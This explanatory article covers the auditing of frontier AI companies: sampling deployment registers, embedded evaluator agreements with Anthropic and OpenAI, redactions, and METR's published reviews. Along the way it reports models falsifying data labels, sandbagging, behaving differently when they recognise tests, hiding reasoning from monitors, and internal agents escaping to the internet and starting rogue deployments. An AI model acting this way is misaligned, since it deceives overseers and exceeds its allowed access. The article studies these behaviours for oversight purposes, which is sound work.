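The company's register lists 400 internal deployments over the past year. Checking one properly means comparing the form with the logs and perhaps talking to the reviewer, so the auditor checks only a sample. The auditor draws the sample at random, because the company could select its best records if it made the choice.

If 5% of the records are exceptions, each record drawn has a 95% chance of being fine. The chance that 59 records in a row are all fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

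0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

So the auditor would miss every exception about 5% of the time. With 58 records the chance is just over 5%, which makes 59 the smallest sample that gets below that common cut-off. (The formula treats the draws as independent. In a register of only 400 the true figure is a little lower, about 4%.)

A clean sample of 59 is therefore decent evidence that fewer than one recorded deployment in twenty lacked a review. But the company claimed that *every* deployment had one. If the true rate of exceptions is 1%, the auditor will miss them all more than half the time, and by the same formula would need to sample 299 records to bring that chance down to 5%. If only one deployment was dangerous, a random 59 out of 400 has only a 15% chance of including it. A sensible auditor would also check all the deployments that look riskiest, such as those of the strongest models or of agents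 with the widest permissions.

One exception in the sample is enough to show that the claim is false, but not how common the problem is. One exception among 59 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%, so the auditor would want to know why the exception occurred and whether the same cause affected other deployments.

Another weakness of random samples is that they describe the past. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling people's conversations with AI models "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." Sampling last year's safety reviews has the same weakness if this year's models need a different kind of review.

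### Deployments that nobody recorded

Now suppose that staff also made 20 deployments that they never entered in the register. The auditor can't sample these deployments, and even checking all 400 entries wouldn't reveal them. The 5% in the calculation above applies only to entries in the register. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

An auditor can check whether the register of deployments is complete by working backwards from the traces that deployments usually leave even when nobody registers them, such as records of chip use, user permissions and network traffic. The auditor picks some of these traces and looks for the matching entries. A run on thousands of chips with no entry would stand out. But small actions can matter just as much, and the paper notes that some of them leave little trace, such as switching off one safety feature or carrying model weights out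 of a data centre on a USB stick. The company also supplies the logs, and it may have left out a system by mistake or on purpose.

A member of staff may already know what the auditor is trying to find out. For example, if an engineer says that her team used the March version for three weeks through an old test server, the auditor knows which server's logs to request and can check within a day or so whether she is right.

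Such a report reveals one case but not how many others exist. Silence is even weaker evidence, because employees may have reasons to hold back from reviewers. Homewood and colleagues list several, including fear of retaliation, worries about breaking confidentiality agreements, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and the money that employees and their coworkers stand to make if the model launches. The researchers suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. An auditor can also test whether the company's reporting channel works, though this requires separate methods.

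### The finding and the repair

A careful auditor might write: "We checked 59 of 400 recorded deployments, chosen at random, and found that 56 met our criterion. We compared the register with computing records for two of the company's five clusters. We cannot say whether the register is complete." This is less satisfying than a certificate, but readers can tell what the auditor does and doesn't know.

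Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, along with anything the auditor left out and why. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication, and the final record should include its objections. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. A finding should lapse when the facts it relies on change. In this example, a new system for granting access to models would be reason enough to test again. The access agreement determines how much of the finding the public can read.

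When a commitment is vague and no internal company document clarifies it, Homewood and colleagues allow a reviewer to report that there isn't enough information to determine compliance. This seems better than generously passing the company, which would give it and everyone else a false sense of security.

Three deployments in the sample had no proper review. Perhaps the review form was optional for short experiments, and some of those experiments went on for months. The company promises to change its software so that nobody can open a model to colleagues until a reviewer has signed off. To check the fix, the auditor tries to get around the new block, then returns some months later and draws a fresh sample from the deployments made since. Someone should also find out what the three models that were not properly reviewed did in the meantime.

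Homewood and colleagues consider three policies for a company that is not yet in compliance: carry on as usual, hold back certain actions until it complies in key areas, or hold them back until it complies everywhere. Even their most demanding package requires compliance only in the key areas before those actions can go ahead. That's reasonable, since a missing signature on a minor form shouldn't delay an urgent security fix, but the company ought to name its key areas before the auditor finds anything wrong in them.

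### Is it too early to audit?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is "putting the cart before the horse". She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and does not oppose outside scrutiny. Her objection concerns loss of control, the risk that AI systems might act against people's wishes in ways that people can no longer stop.

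She argues that an auditor can't verify that this risk is low, because nobody has a settled way to measure it. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Forecasts are unreliable even a few months ahead, since AI may suddenly speed up AI research. The companies' claims are also too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

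Krywko reports that in August 2026, Transluce's researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning doesn't show this, so an auditor would find it harder to tell whether a test had captured a model's ordinary behaviour.

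Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence than check existing claims. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, and researchers outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which is hard to do from a verdict alone.

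Her argument is strong against any auditor who offers to certify that a company's AI is under control, but much weaker against the audit of internal deployments described above. An auditor can check whether a reviewer signed before the first user logged in without a science of loss of control. The same is largely true of many claims about process and security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* already gives guidance on assessing evidence about governance, controls on training data and secure development. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, and argues that AI needs suitable content to go with it. BABL AI sells audits, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the standard does exist. As for that content, even Brundage and colleagues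 admit that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits exist yet.

Plain facts, such as OpenAI's June 27 alert, can also bear on the risk that Cotra cares about most. METR wants the public to know whether each developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably, but an auditor can find out whether the monitoring covered every agent, how long alerts went unanswered and whether agents could edit their own logs.

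Auditors may check what is easy to check, and readers may mistake a clean result for proof of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect companies more than people. Auditors can make both mistakes less likely by showing their evidence, as Cotra does. For the safety reviews, they can publish how many records they checked, how many failed and why. For loss of control, they can publish what they saw the models do and what the safeguards caught, without giving a pass mark.

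## What access do auditors get, and who controls publication?

Auditors can publish only the evidence that a developer lets them see and is willing to release. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company's offices or systems for a period. The terms of these arrangements largely determine what the public can learn from the evaluators' work.

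### From the public product to internal messages

The lowest level of access is what every customer has. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the developers' involvement. An assessor who gets dangerous instructions from a public model has shown that its safeguards can fail. But if the model refuses, the assessor doesn't know whether it can't produce the instructions or a safeguard is blocking them.

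A developer can also let assessors use a model before its release. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

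Auditors get stronger evidence from a less restricted model. Some developers supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. If specialists can't get useful laboratory advice from that version, the model probably can't give it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups tested its models for hacking and biological risks both with and without safeguards. Some could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helped them spot models that were deliberately underperforming.

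Even with access, an assessor may settle little in only a few days. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's real tendencies.

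An assessor who has a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the accompanying records can find out when a behaviour first appeared and whether the training rewarded it. Suppose a model cheats at one checkpoint and has stopped by the next. The records might show that staff repaired a faulty task, or that they penalised only the cheating that a monitor caught, in which case the model may have learned to hide it. The finished model could look the same in both cases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident.

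Documents and interviews let outsiders judge a company's reasoning as well as its models. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. OpenAI arranged a narrower review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had trained a dangerous version to estimate what an attacker could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so assessors examined the method and results instead, and OpenAI changed its process in response. Reviewers can find bad arguments or missing experiments this way, but they still depend on the results the company gives them.

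Internal messages reveal even more, because staff wrote them for each other and not for an auditor. They can show objections that the final document leaves out, and who knew about a problem and when. For instance, an outsider who could search OpenAI's messages in June 2026 might have learned that one team had already seen agents getting onto the internet.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI used to have the final say over what its testers published. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publication and treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so testers couldn't freely explain the conditions they had worked under.

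In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman followed with a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication because the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe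 all its work with reviewers, and OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports.

Anthropic gave METR the widest access that either company has announced. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

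Anthropic gives less access and narrower rights to publish to its other evaluators, including SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and approves reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, while those firms learn how its models work.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of what they published about their terms. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

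| Evaluator | What it examines, and for how long | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company; six people, ongoing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Firms new to Anthropic | Varies; less access than METR has | Anthropic signs off the report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff conversations needs confirmation |
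| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, probably followed by a test of its monitoring | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

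METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run, which matters because the worst problem may be one that nobody thought to put in the contract. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, has a different role that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September would give companies time to fix problems first. A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a way around a safeguard, since attackers could use it before the company fixes the problem, but much less sense if the evaluator has found that managers ignored a warning.

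Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how an evaluator and a company would settle a disagreement. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

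The agreements and the evaluators' own policies contain some protection against conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any fee that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts and security risks. This is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who examines it.

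Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, and the evaluators have little power to stop them from leaving. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at will, and that the comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading. The terms Transluce published don't cover what would happen if OpenAI ended the pilot early. An evaluator can also leave, which might embarrass the company, but it would lose its access.

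### Talking to employees

At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She said none of the four could read the company's internal messages on Slack.

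Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and report what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

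There are decent reasons for this rule. The engineer may have remembered the wrong week or repeated a rumour, and might not have spoken so openly if every remark could end up in a public report. But the rule works well only if evaluators can check most things themselves, because when they can see fewer records, they depend more on OpenAI to confirm bad news about itself.

The need for advance approval is a bigger problem for an employee who wants to raise a concern. Someone who isn't on the list can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to tell the company before the conversation can proceed. That person may know about the test server that nobody listed. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Neither is much help to someone who doesn't want their employer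 to know they spoke.

Apollo Research obtained a right that the 2025 contract excerpts withheld. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can list the questions it wasn't able to assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Within weeks, Apollo was publicly complaining about its access.

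### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce had already described its own access as "not comparable" to that standard. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought it had retreated from the pledge. Von Arx questioned whether access was employee-like if auditors could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack.

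Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, answered that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Both points may be true, and it can be sensible to start small when first trying a difficult arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But on the terms the evaluators have published, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman said it would do.

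The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, a comment that didn't address Apollo's access.

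Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to provide more later. However, the company's November announcement had already listed what Apollo would receive in the first of two stages, including "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour and researchers who could explain them. The word "selected" allows OpenAI some discretion, but access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that list. If Meinke described the offer accurately, OpenAI had narrowed the access it announced. OpenAI could correct any error in his account by publishing what it offered.

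The assessment was supposed to test four claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
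3. Models never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo had records from one part of one model's training. These provided some evidence about the first claim, for that part only, and almost none about the third, which concerns what models did after staff started using them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

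Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In September, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because limited access was better than none. As of December 5, it was still negotiating with OpenAI.

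### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything mainly because malicious people could use some of the information and because some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong. An attacker could learn which questions the model answers well from a full account of a biological test, and an intruder could use a precise description of a monitor's blind spots to evade the monitor.

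Access also creates a security risk before anyone publishes anything, because someone could take over an evaluator's account or a rival could hire an evaluator for what they know. To guard against leaks, the evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Banning evaluators from working at two labs at once would reduce the risk further, but it would also remove a considerable benefit, since someone who knows both companies from the inside can notice that one has stopped doing something the other considers essential.

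Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. A company that sees the questions may train its models on them, deliberately or by accident, making later scores unreliable. *Position* (2025) examines cryptographic and hardware methods that could let outsiders test a model while each side protects its own information.

Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company said its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This might be a real safety reason, since publishing a technique that speeds up AI research could make the whole industry move faster. But the same technique is worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Readers who can't see the redacted material can't tell whether safety or commercial value mattered more, and voters and governments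 badly need evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating.

Secrecy also hinders safety work. Cotra wants rivals to copy each other's safety methods, but they can do so mainly through publication, because sharing detailed information in private is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists would also weigh safety against speed differently, since they stand to gain much less from faster development. Cotra doesn't expect complete openness, though. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

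If a company removes evidence from a report, readers need to know that it did so and how much this affected the conclusions. Otherwise they can't easily tell a report whose best evidence was removed from one that never had any or one that shows all of it. METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warned that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR gave no such warning and said that the text describes every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers can check less of the reasoning in the first report than in the second, so they have to rely more on METR's judgement.

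These notices reveal few secrets, so companies have little excuse for refusing them. They also protect the evaluator, who would otherwise be endorsing an argument that readers can't properly assess. But a vague notice isn't enough. "We removed some confidential details" could refer to the name of a server or to the only experiment that contradicted the conclusion. If the company won't let the evaluator describe the removed evidence, the evaluator should at least be free to state which conclusions depend on it and whether it would have written them differently without the cuts.

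Readers can't tell from even a good notice whether a redaction was justified. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Checking whether OpenAI follows this rule requires seeing both the original and redacted versions. Transluce's arrangement lets the Safety and Security Committee compare them, although the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, not to the public.

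Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one of them. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test. If Transluce found signs of something similar in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee, but the public would have to wait for OpenAI to disclose it.

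## What have outside assessments of AI companies found?

Much of what the public knows from outsiders with deep access to AI companies comes from METR. It has agreed with Anthropic more than once that the catastrophic risk from the company's models at the time was low. But it has also found weak arguments, a wrong answer about how Anthropic trained its models, and an estimate that Anthropic stated more firmly in public than in private.

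### Could Claude sabotage people's work?

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. A model might hide a weakness in code, for example, or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic examined nine such pathways and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

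- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. For each major claim, it judged whether the reasoning was sound, whether Anthropic had given enough information, and whether METR agreed.

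METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but disagreed with it mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with deceptive motives would almost certainly show signs of them, because it would struggle to work out how to hide them without writing down any of its reasoning. METR thought this might be true of a complicated plan but not of a simple habit. If reinforcement learning had rewarded a model for cheating without mentioning it, the model could have picked up the habit without ever writing about it. It could have learned to recognise tests in the same way, so its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests was weaker evidence than the company thought. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

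METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided which kinds of sabotage would be too complex for the model. Poisoning training data might be easy at a company that took no precautions.

The review's most useful result came from METR asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. Several concerned whether training had taught the model to leave misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

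This looks like an honest mistake, but an auditor who had accepted the first answer would have repeated it to the public. The final documents also make the original argument look stronger than it was. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed problems in the meantime.

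METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for a good deal of its information. It wanted to compare the company's checklist answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact people privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview provides limited reassurance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which were important to its judgement of the model's abilities. It could not publish the company's checklist answers.

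METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage, which is only weak evidence that staff had no concerns. METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

### Could agents inside AI companies go rogue?

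The 2025 review began with Anthropic's argument about particular models, but METR chose its own question for its next large project, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

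METR assessed companies on a schedule because this risk depends on what agents can access inside a company and how closely staff monitor them, not on launch dates. The assessment covered each company from February 16 to March 16, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests and used public evidence, such as system cards. It then sorted the facts into three categories: means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report, but none of the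 four had the right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to get substantially worse within months. (METR has also tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents.)

METR was judging what agents could have done, not reporting what they did. The break-in at Hugging Face that July doesn't fully confirm its warning either, because OpenAI's staff had started those agents. But the agents then worked for days in places where nobody at OpenAI knew they were, so the warning looks reasonable in hindsight.

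No single company could have published this assessment, since none of them can test its rivals' internal models. But readers still don't know how the four companies compare, because METR avoided inviting comparisons and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', readers may not be able to tell which from the public report.

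The companies could also withdraw without public disclosure at any point before they approved the use of their information. All four named participants stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It stood by its findings and called for clearer disclosure rules next time. METR's candour is welcome, but readers still have to rely on its judgment of what was relevant.

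### The factor of two

METR's third large assessment concerned a single number. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, each advance could hasten the next and leave people less time to test each new model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's own contribution, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The policy's requirement for an outside review depends partly on whether models can accelerate research this much.

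In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk in Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging how much the model speeds them up. METR still accepted the conclusion, based on other evidence.

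The next risk report came out in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests were no longer hard enough for its models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

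METR was right about this. With this much uncertainty, there is no meaningful difference between 1.97 and 2, and readers of the public version could not tell that Anthropic was so close to the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was still defensible, since its best guess was below the threshold. In a companion review published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

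### How fast is Anthropic improving?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the main assessment, METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. METR held about 15 interviews. Anthropic showed it training metrics, computing use, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

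The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For an unreleased model, one useful date was when most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that interpretation hard to defend.

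The assessment produced several numbers that are easy to confuse.

| Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | The result when METR included other developers' models |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |
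| About 12 | How much faster Anthropic's staff felt their best internal model made their own work |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty about how fast Anthropic is improving, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Most of these benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks with answers that software or people can grade. Nobody knows how far the faster progress extends to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

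METR then tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

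The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how it could be consistent with a company-wide factor of two, despite the large difference.

Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. Under other reasonable assumptions the multiple is nearer 2.5, and Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

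Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To work two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because a company that works faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Her estimate is close to what the staff reported, but the two rough numbers could agree by chance, and she calls hers very uncertain.

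Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Whether it has crossed it depends on the baseline and on how much of the speedup AI caused, which the headline figure doesn't show. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's period, the speedup would be smaller under the policy. And if the pace doubled but AI caused only 80% of the increase, AI alone brought it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Still, the threshold has probably served its purpose as an early warning if people can dispute the result only by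 arguing over such details.

### What readers have to take on trust

After Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader who saw all the evidence might therefore disagree with METR without either having made a mistake.

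The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. Readers can see and dispute the benchmark analysis behind the figure of 1.9, but Cotra notes that they can't see METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

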